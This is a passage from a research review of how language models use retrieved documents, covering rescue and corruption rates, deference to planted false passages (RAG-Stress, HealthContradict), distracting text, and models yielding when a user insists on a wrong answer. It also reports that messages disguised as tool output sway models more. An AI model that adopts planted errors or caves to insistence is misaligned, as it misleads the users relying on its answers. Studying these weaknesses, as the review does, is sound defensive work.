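These models were wrong on more than 80% of the questions, so they had a great deal to gain. Yet even with the answer in front of them, they failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they couldn't answer alone, and they lost 42% to 100% of the answers they had right. (The 100% loss is for the smallest model, which knew only 11 answers.)

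The most common error was a reply with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which made up 61% to 100% of failures depending on the model. Asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model replied that Jutland is a large body of water. Refusals came second for the 1.5B and 7B models, at 20% and 24% of failures. In one refusal, the 3B model said it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the name was in the passage. The instruction to answer from the context doesn't seem to be the cause. In a smaller test with ordinary search results, the 3B model scored 12.0% under that instruction and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, compared with 19.5% without any passages.

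In the search columns, the 7B model read the evidence better than the 1.5B model, correcting a larger share of its errors and keeping a larger share of its right answers. It still lost more accuracy overall because its greater knowledge gave it twice as many right answers to lose.

These rescue rates probably understate what small models can do. A passage qualified if the answer's wording appeared anywhere in it, so one that mentioned Denmark in another context would have counted for the Jutland question. The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's rescue rate from 14.6% to about 21%. Models did far better in the test on Mexican regulations, where the supplied text did answer the question.

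Weaker models also lost more in a large medical comparison. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with four search methods and four collections: research abstracts, textbooks, a general question-and-answer site and a site where doctors answer patients. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, with the range across the four collections.

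| Model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |

The weakest model lost the most, up to seven points, while Qwen2.5-72B never lost more than two, which is the reverse of what the rule predicts. Llama-3.1-70B lost about four points with one collection and gained half a point with another, so the effect of retrieval can vary even for the same model. On questions that required written answers, the models' scores barely changed on average, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored these answers mainly by how much wording they shared with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether they are medically correct.

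### How much of the loss comes from poor retrieval?

A model that does worse with irrelevant passages may still do well with good ones, so these losses could come from poor search results. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They used a search component to retrieve 16 passages for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages, as well as the answers GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave with and without them. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages.

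Both models got worse, and which one lost more depends on the measure. The share of answers free of factual errors fell six points from 68% for GPT-4o, and one point from 39.5% for Llama. But Llama's coverage of the essential content fell 5.4 points, while GPT-4o's fell only 0.4. Irrelevant passages also misled Llama more. Its statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one, compared with 97.1% and 95.2% for GPT-4o.

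Kim and colleagues then improved the retrieval by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes and the best number of passages, Llama gained 12 points over its score without retrieval on one set of exam questions and 8.2 points on a harder set. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets, but nothing on three others where it already scored 86% to 93% without retrieval. Poor retrieval therefore explains much of the original loss for both models, while GPT-4o's lack of improvement on the easier sets fits the simple rule.

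In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B excerpts from major HIV guidelines. Both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and factual recall fell slightly, and they often replied that the excerpts lacked the necessary information. Once the researchers removed the questions that drew those replies, Llama did better with the excerpts on exam questions and complex patient cases but worse on basic questions, such as how HIV is transmitted. MedGemma, the stronger model, improved only on the exam questions. This fits the idea that evidence helps a model where it needs help, but the groups of questions were tiny, with only ten exam questions before the removals, and the researchers chose which questions to keep based on the models' own replies.

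It is harder to tell how much retrieval affected the results in Ren's midwifery app. A better search component raised the share of useful passages for the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts in the small model's answers stayed at about 13%. Ren concludes that the main problem is how the model uses the passages. But even with the better search, the passages' average relevance was only 2.13 out of 6, and the choice of passage could change the model's advice. When a question described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the search found a section on treatment and the model named specific drugs. When the question called the same condition "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the model recommended only "an antiemetic". Ren gives no separate relevance figure for the HealthBench questions, so weak retrieval may also have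 contributed to the loss at 33B.

The most favourable results come from *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3, on 1,500 questions. The models were given between five and 100 passages, found by searching all of Wikipedia. Every model did at least as well with passages as without them in more than 80% of comparisons. The models also scored above 80% on measures of whether extra passages made answers worse and whether the order of the passages mattered. Most models generally became more accurate as they received more passages.

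Pandey's questions came from two of the same three sources, but Pandey searched only about 2% of Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for 16.3% of the questions. Cao and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, so different wording didn't automatically count as an error. Better retrieval and fairer scoring probably explain much of the difference in results.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it seems, however, because an answer that is wrong both with and without the evidence counts as no worse. A model that answered every question wrong without the evidence would therefore score 100%. This helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored as more robust than the 70B version, which answers more questions correctly without the evidence and so has more correct answers that the evidence could turn wrong.

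### Need for the evidence and ability to read it

If poor retrieval were the whole explanation, good passages would help every model that needed them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this with 100 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. They chose questions for which, in another language model's judgement, every search method had found enough information to give the answer. These are the results with a standard keyword search:

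| Model | Without passages | With relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% |

Without passages, all five models scored not far above the 33% expected from random guessing, so they needed the evidence about equally. With passages, Llama-3.1-70B gained 25 points. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size and received the same passages, dropped three points, which could easily be chance. Size, closed-book accuracy and passage quality can't explain that difference. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, all five models scored lower than they had with no documents.

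The benefit of evidence therefore depends on two things: how much a model needs it and how well the model reads it. Need is the share of questions a model would get wrong alone and that the evidence could answer. Reading ability includes finding the answer in a passage and setting aside whatever doesn't help, so it affects both the rescue rate and the corruption rate. Larger models tend to need evidence less and read it better. Because these tendencies work in opposite directions, the benefit can rise with size, fall with size, or rise and then fall, as with these three invented models:

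| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without evidence | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Rescue rate | 15% | 60% | 70% |
| Corruption rate | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Net change in points | +2.0 | +25.0 | −0.2 |

The small model needs the evidence most but can hardly use it, while the large one reads best but has little left to gain.

Real models don't all follow this progression, because knowledge and reading ability don't always improve together. Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, answered more of Cao and colleagues' questions correctly than OpenAI's o3-mini when neither had any documents. With documents, it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had without them. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly without documents but not with them. If it had kept those right answers, it would have scored higher than o3-mini with documents too.

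*RAGGED* (2024), an earlier comparison of retrieval settings, also found that some models kept improving as they received more passages, while others did best with only a few and got worse with more. It tested models such as Flan-T5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so its advice on how many passages to supply is no longer very reliable.

The newer studies are also limited by the age of the models they tested. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, which account for many of the losses described here, date from 2024, and Gemma 3 dates from 2025. The most recent are Gemma 4 in the midwifery app and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the oral cancer test. None of the studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably know more of the answers to public exam questions, so retrieval would add less. But when a question depends on a hospital's internal protocols or a guideline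 that changed last month, a strong model may need the evidence as much as a weak one does, and it will gain more if it also reads the evidence better.

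## Why do some models follow a wrong document while others ignore a right one?

When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to choose which to follow, even if it reads the passage perfectly. A model that accepts passages more readily tends to keep fewer wrong answers (under-use) but give up more right ones (over-deference). To reduce both errors at once, a model has to get better at telling right passages from wrong ones.

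### Measuring both errors in one model

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured both errors on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They collected 920 pairs of web pages giving opposite answers, and used published scientific evidence to decide which page was correct. Each model answered with no page, with the correct page, with the incorrect page and with both. Two conditional rates follow:

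rate of staying wrong = wrong alone and with the correct page ÷ wrong alone

rate of turning wrong = right alone but wrong with the incorrect page ÷ right alone

The rate of staying wrong is one minus the rescue rate, measured with correct evidence, and the rate of turning wrong is the corruption rate, measured with incorrect evidence.

Zhang and colleagues give these rates for two models. Llama-3.1-8B stayed wrong 66.5% of the time and turned wrong 58.7% of the time. Meditron3-8B, which is the same model with further medical training, stayed wrong 38.3% of the time and turned wrong 31.9% of the time. For all eight models they give accuracy, in percent:

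| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both pages, by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0–27.6 |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4–57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0–68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 63.2–70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 54.4–59.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6–79.8 |
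| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 78.8–83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 81.1–94.5 |

Medical training made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate with both correct and incorrect pages. It made Qwen2.5-7B 10.9 points more accurate with correct pages but 13.2 points less accurate with incorrect ones, so it seems to have simply made the model more likely to follow the page, right or wrong. GPT-4.1-mini is also very likely to follow the page. Its accuracies imply that it still missed less than 23% of the questions it had missed alone when given a correct page, and that it missed at least 47% of those it had answered correctly alone when given an incorrect one.

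A model's closed-book accuracy predicts little about how much an incorrect page will lower its score. Four of the models scored between 80% and 84% without a document, but their scores ranged from 41.5% to 60.8% when they were given an incorrect page.

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a correct page than with none, losing about a fifth of its right answers. The pages average more than 2,300 words, so poor reading may explain this better than distrust. The test also inflates some models' scores because the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs. A model that always answered "no" would beat several of the scores in the table.

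### One edited assertion, fifteen systems

The broadest comparison of over-deference is *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven models through their providers' online services (API models), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents. Search agents are models that look things up over several steps, and developers had trained these four by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The researchers switched off live search and gave every system the same fixed passages.

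The researchers edited one assertion in one passage so that it supported a specific wrong answer of the same type as the right one. They then tested each system with two instructions. Under the strict one, it was to treat the documents as the main source of truth and answer from them even if they seemed mistaken. Under the permissive one, it was to prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. For one question, the right answer was the game series Tomb Raider, and the edited passage gave Uncharted. Llama-3-8B kept its right answer under the permissive instruction but switched to Uncharted under the strict one.

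The researchers also placed the key assertion near the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which makes six combinations of instruction and position. The main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = answers that match the planted wrong answer and not the right one ÷ questions the model got right with no passages

Answers that were already wrong don't count as misled, and neither do refusals or other mistakes. The table shows how often models were misled, in percent, averaged over the three positions. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and the medical questions come from the US licensing exam.

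| Systems | TriviaQA, permissive | TriviaQA, strict | HotpotQA, permissive | HotpotQA, strict | Medical, permissive | Medical, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven API models | 9.8 | 21.9 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 11.1 | 24.0 |
| Four open models | 24.5 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 42.7 | 23.4 | 40.3 |
| Four search agents | 37.6 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 49.9 | 40.1 | 49.9 |

On TriviaQA, the three groups' rates don't overlap. Under the strict instruction, the API models ranged from 15.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.8% for HY4-Preview, the open models from 33.5% to 42.1%, and the search agents from 44.0% to 49.6%. The strict instruction more than doubled the API models' average rate. With unedited passages, the instruction changed average accuracy on TriviaQA by half a point or less in every group, so the extra deference had almost no benefit when the evidence was good.

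The search agents often followed planted errors even when the instruction allowed them to rely on their own knowledge. Training that rewards a model for finding answers in documents could plausibly teach it to trust those documents. But these agents also differ from the other systems in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues don't attribute the result to this training.

Errors near the end of the passage misled the systems most on average. A follow-up on two models supports part of this pattern. Under the strict instruction, errors at the end misled them about 10 percentage points more often than errors in the middle.

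### Why the ranking is uncertain

Each system's misleading rate covers only the questions it answered correctly without the supplied evidence. This excludes mistakes the system was already making, but it makes systems hard to compare because each has its own set of questions.

Suppose false passages mislead two models at the same rates, changing 10% of their correct answers about famous facts and 50% of those about obscure ones. Without a passage, Model A correctly answers 80 questions about famous facts and 20 about obscure ones. False passages change 18 of those 100 answers, or 18%. Model B correctly answers the same 80 questions about famous facts and 80 about obscure ones, so false passages change 48 of its 160 answers, or 30%. Model B appears easier to mislead only because more of its correct answers are about obscure facts.

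Guessing has the opposite effect, because a lucky correct answer should be easy to overturn. Mistral-7B answered 368 of 1,000 Chinese medical exam questions correctly. If each question has four options, random guessing would get about 250, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. Llama-3-8B got 583 English medical questions right but only 412 Chinese ones, and its strict misleading rate was higher in Chinese (48.9% against 41.7%). For Qwen3-8B, which answered more of the Chinese questions correctly, the rate was lower in Chinese. The two exams contain different questions, so language may not be the cause.

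The gap between API models and the rest is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. Differences of a few points within a group are much weaker evidence, especially since Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error for the fifteen systems. A fairer ranking would use only questions that all the systems got right.

The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In a separate audit of two of the open models, the other passages in the prompt contained neither the right answer nor the planted one. Llama-3-8B's strict misleading rate was 64.5% in that audit, compared with 38.3% in the main test. The audit also used a different selection of questions and a compressed copy of the model, but the lack of passages supporting the right answer may explain much of the increase.

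### What a stricter instruction gains

That audit also measured whether stricter instructions correct more errors, which would be the best argument for using them. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B the same 500 TriviaQA questions. Harmful override is the misleading rate with edited passages. Correction is a rescue rate with unedited passages, meaning the share of questions a model missed alone that it got right with the passages.

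| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful override, permissive | 50.5% | 54.2% |
| Harmful override, strict | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Correction, permissive | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Correction, strict | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

The strict instruction clearly increased harm but produced no established gain in correction, and the intervals allow a gain of at most one or two points. On the 232 questions that both models answered correctly without passages, harm rose by 17.7 points for Llama and 9.9 for Qwen, so differences between the models' question sets don't explain the increase. Across all 500 questions, the strict instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.4 points when the passages were correct.

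This is good evidence that greater deference to supplied documents doesn't always correct more errors, though it comes from only two small models and one kind of question. Both models already used correct passages fairly well under the permissive instruction, so a stricter one may have had little room to improve this.

Telling the model to check whether a passage applies might work better. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested such an instruction on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their 959 multiple-choice questions include some about the minimum wage in a particular state on a particular date. They wrote three short contexts for each question. For a question about California at the start of 2015, the correct context gives the 2015 wage, the out-of-scope context truthfully gives the 2016 wage, and the false context gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.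 The models could also answer "insufficient information".

With no instruction about how to use the context, the false claim alone led the models to the wrong figure on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly, and the out-of-scope claim did so on 29.3%. Adding the correct context cut these rates to 21.0% and 0.9%. Order mattered for false claims, which misled the models 38.1% of the time when placed before the correct context and 3.9% when placed after it.

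Larger Qwen3 models appear easier to mislead. The false claim alone misled the 8B version 63.7% of the time, the 14B version 70.9% and the 32B version 85.4%. But the three versions started with 388, 454 and 512 right answers, so the rate may have risen only because the larger versions had more weakly held answers to lose, like Model B above.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from applicable context, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if it was missing or contradictory. With the out-of-scope claim alone, the models gave the planted wrong answer 15.1% of the time, down from 29.3%, mainly because they answered less often. They abstained 77.9% of the time, mostly in compliance with the instruction, and right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. But accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 91.3% when the only context was the correct one. A false claim on its own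 still misled the models 69.4% of the time, since nothing in the prompt showed that it was false and they had been told not to use what they knew.

### Who appears to be making the claim

In the arithmetic trials by Kawada and Kellis, the prior weight (how much of the model's own preference remains) was lower when a claim came from a tool than when it came from a user, so the source label alone can change the answer. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1,000 to 1, and a message multiplies the wrong answer's odds by 20. If the message comes from a user and the prior weight is 0.5, the model's lead shrinks to about 32 to 1 (1,000^0.5), which is still more than the factor of 20, so the model gives the right answer. If the message comes from a tool and the prior weight is 0.3, the lead shrinks to about 8 to 1 (1,000^0.3), and the model gives the wrong answer.

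It can be sensible to trust a calculator more than a passer-by, but a model can't verify that a message labelled as a calculator's output really is one. Kawada and Kellis found that a message had more influence when it occupied the slot for tool output, and also when it came from a user but described a number as a calculator's report. Both the slot and the wording are part of the text the model reads, so anyone who can write that part of the text can pass off their own message as the tool's. They suggest having software outside the model check tool outputs for a cryptographic tag that an impostor couldn't forge.

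A model can also give a claim more weight because it made the claim earlier or because a user insists on it. Pagadala and colleagues tested both, using passages that contained the right answer. In one condition, the model's earlier wrong answer appeared as its own confident statement. In another, a user claimed to be certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same passages without an earlier claim.

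| Model | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Two of the four models were almost unaffected by the insisting message, while Nemotron lost a third of the questions. Of the 383 questions Nemotron had answered correctly with the passages alone, it adopted the user's answer on 166. gpt-oss lost 67 right answers, but 34 of those became refusals and only 19 became the user's answer. The message changed the speaker and the wording and added a request for confirmation, so the experiment can't show which change caused the losses.

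### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Models can follow a wrong document even when they are able to recognise the error. Kawada and Kellis found that models often use answers they reject when asked to judge them. The clearest results come from logic puzzles with a list of conditions, such as "A or B must be true" and "B and C can't both be true". Checking a proposed solution is easy because the model only has to go through the conditions one by one. Yet models that correctly rejected an invalid solution when asked to judge it adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid solution and then adopted them all. On science problems, models adopted up to 99.4% of the answers they rejected.

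Kawada and Kellis describe this with a quantity they call the recruitment gain:

effect of checking on the answer = recruitment gain × strength of the model's verdict

The verdict's strength is the log odds the model gives to the proposal being valid when asked to judge it. If the gain is zero, even a very confident rejection has no effect on the answer. A model can therefore get much better at judging proposals without becoming any harder to mislead.

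Rejecting a document affected its later use most where checking took the least effort, and extended reasoning made one model adopt fewer wrong answers. So the gap between judging and answering isn't fixed across all models and ways of running them. The gap also doesn't show that a model recognized the error while answering, because it judged and answered in separate requests.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. Asked whether an out-of-scope context applied to the question, the models correctly rejected it 62.4% of the time. Rejecting a context made them much less likely to follow it, but didn't always stop them. On questions they had answered correctly without context, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they had rejected the context and 66.1% when they had accepted it. OLMo-2-13B chose the wrong answer on 62.3% of the questions whose context it had judged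 inapplicable, compared with 7% to 19% for the other five models.

### How the task and the strength of prior knowledge change the winner

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models keep their trained answers or follow the supplied text. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time when a passage had the correct name swapped for another. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed fluently written counter-evidence about 96% of the time. A swapped name can leave details in the passage that fit only the original name, which may make a model less likely to follow the passage.

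*ClashEval*, by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024), was an early study of how the strength of a model's prior affects its use of evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, its materials included pages of drug information in which GPT-4o had altered the dosages.

Jeripity Venkata asked five models the same 450 questions, such as who directed a film, under different conditions, with a one-sentence false statement in the prompt. In one condition, only the statement preceded the question. In another, the conversation also contained the model's own earlier answer. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also included an instruction to use either only the document or the model's own knowledge. Wikipedia page views determined which facts counted as obscure or well known. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the false answer.

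| Model | False statement alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. Telling them to use their own knowledge cut the rate to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 but only to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3, which still followed the false statement on 39.4% of well-known facts. A developer who tested this instruction only on GPT-5.5 would greatly overestimate how well it protects DeepSeek V3.

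Strong prior knowledge helped mainly when the model's own earlier answer was in the conversation. Given only the false statement, GPT-5.5 followed it as readily for well-known facts as for obscure ones. When the conversation also included its own answer, it followed the statement less often, mostly on well-known facts. These figures aren't corruption rates, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they gave up were already wrong. DeepSeek also gave neither its earlier answer nor the false one in about a quarter of the trials that displayed its earlier answer, which makes it seem to have kept that answer more often than it did.

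Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models clearly under-used the supplied passage in some cases and deferred to it too much in others. They identified the answers that each of six models gave consistently, then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that disagreed, or an implausible one that disagreed. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. They used the same passages in tasks that required copying a sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from the model's own knowledge, or combining the passage with that knowledge.

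When asked to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones, so believable errors did far more damage. When asked to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge, so this knowledge interfered despite the instruction to ignore it. All six models showed both weaknesses to some degree.

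Conflict between a document and what a model learned in training had little effect on tasks that only required copying. That may explain why Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document every time when told to, since the answer was in a single sentence that they could copy. Models seem to under-use a document when they have to interpret an implausible passage.

This also affects scores in other studies, because researchers often use a language model to grade answers. In one case from Sun and colleagues, a passage on home remedies for toothache recommended motor oil. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The answer being graded repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o, the grader, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (0.79, where 1 is perfect) than the humans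 agreed with each other (0.90).

### When the right document never gets used

A search agent may also seem to ignore a right document for reasons unrelated to trust. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents over a collection of about 100,000 documents. Even with a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Returning 20 results per search instead of five found more of the right documents but changed accuracy by only half a percentage point.

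Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy over a neutral passage by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned nothing, although it had the passage from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Its low score therefore came largely from failing to finish, which an instruction to trust documents more would not fix. These runs covered only about 25 questions per model, so the percentages are rough.

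### When deference is what the user wants

Whether a model should follow a false document can depend entirely on the question. Someone who asks what notice period a lease requires wants the figure in the lease, even if it breaks the law. If they ask how much notice the law requires, they want the model to recognize that the lease is wrong, though it may have the same document and the same knowledge in both cases.

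A model should also defer to a document that is newer than its training, such as a refund policy that changed last week. But if a web page recommends motor oil for toothache, the model should reject that advice when a patient asks about toothache, and report it accurately when an editor is checking the page.

Several of the error rates above therefore include answers where the model was following instructions. A model that answers Uncharted under the strict instruction in RAG-Stress has done as it was told. HealthContradict told models to answer from the given page, so the rate at which their answers went from right to wrong partly measures compliance. The permissive results in RAG-Stress are better evidence of a fault, because the models were allowed to use what they knew and still adopted the planted error.

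A model can sometimes avoid the choice by reporting the disagreement and giving both answers. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving models two conflicting passages and asking them to acknowledge both positions. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was absurd, so even a strong model often left something out. Most conflict tests can't detect this ability. RAG-Stress required a single short answer and HealthContradict required a "yes" or "no", so a model could not report that its sources disagreed.

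## Why does irrelevant material lower accuracy, and does it affect all models alike?

Many models answer less accurately when the prompt contains irrelevant text, even though they could ignore the text if they recognized it as irrelevant. Such text doesn't suggest a different answer, as a document that contradicts the model does.

Irrelevant text may be random, like a string of made-up words, or it may be ordinary prose about another subject. It may also be a look-alike, which resembles the question without helping to answer it. Researchers often call this a "hard negative". In an example from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a simple problem begins "You have a cat and a dog" and includes an added sentence about the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams.

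In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell dramatically. Telling the model to ignore it helped, as did sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Models have improved a great deal since then, but irrelevant information still distracts them.

### What each kind of text costs

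Lee and colleagues built their test from eleven existing sets of questions and tasks that cover answering from documents, reasoning, tool use, and social bias and other alignment problems. They presented each of the 2,766 questions on its own, after random documents, after an unrelated chat history and after look-alike text. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the look-alikes, and the researchers removed any that changed or revealed the right answer. All seven models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

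Look-alike text reportedly lowered models' overall scores by 30% to 81%. These figures use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model that lost 81%, for instance, scored 0.8 out of 100 on one set of tool-use tasks. The table instead shows the ordinary average of each model's eleven published scores.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chat | Look-alike text |
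|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Every kind of added text lowered the average of all seven models, and look-alikes lowered it the most in every case. The models differ much less on this measure, losing between 15 and 24 points to look-alikes. A loss of about 22 points is still far more serious for the weakest model, which started at only 48.5.

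The models' average losses are similar, but their losses on individual tasks differ widely. With look-alikes, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on one set of questions that require several documents, but less than five on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 lost about seven points on the same document questions and 35 on the mathematics. gpt-oss-120b lost less than five on each. The mathematics set has only 30 problems, but these gaps are too wide to be mostly chance.

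A few of the look-alikes may have done damage by suggesting a wrong answer, not just by distracting the models, since Lee and colleagues describe the ones for their science questions as "conflicting". Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers compared irrelevant text of the same total length, mixtures of different kinds did more harm than any one kind alone.

Larger Qwen3 models generally lost less accuracy. Robustness improved noticeably between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

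### When resemblance hurts and when it helps

Lee and colleagues also scored how similar each added text was to its question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer added texts didn't produce longer reasoning, so the researchers think the models were checking the similar text for information it didn't contain.

They then generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained look-alikes, longer answers were less accurate on every set tested, while without look-alikes they were more accurate on some sets and less accurate on others. Longer reasoning may not be the cause of the errors, since a confused model may both write more and make more mistakes. The similarity result also partly repeats the table above, because the most similar texts would mostly be the ones chosen or written as look-alikes.

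Resemblance matters in practice because search components select for it. Amiraz and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that strong search components return more distracting irrelevant passages than weak ones do. A better search component finds the answer more often, but when it doesn't, its passages are more likely to mislead the model.

More similar distractors don't always do more harm. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), switching from low-similarity to high-similarity distractors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies. On a third task, labelled "context", it raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8%.

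Accuracy also depends on the kind of similarity. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of distractor in prompts of about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B all lost the most accuracy to distractors in the same format. When the distractors had names very close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 98.3%. Strong models can apparently tell similar names apart quite easily.

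Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of distracting text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors (passages that look relevant but aren't) in prompts of a fixed length and found that their effect on accuracy was nonlinear.

Related text can help even when it lacks the answer, by showing what kind of answer is expected. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top responses included "love" and "football". After the researchers added a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, the top responses shifted to words such as "Spanish". Irrelevant or random text, by contrast, slightly lowered the score that most of the models tested gave to the right answer.

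### Does reasoning protect a model?

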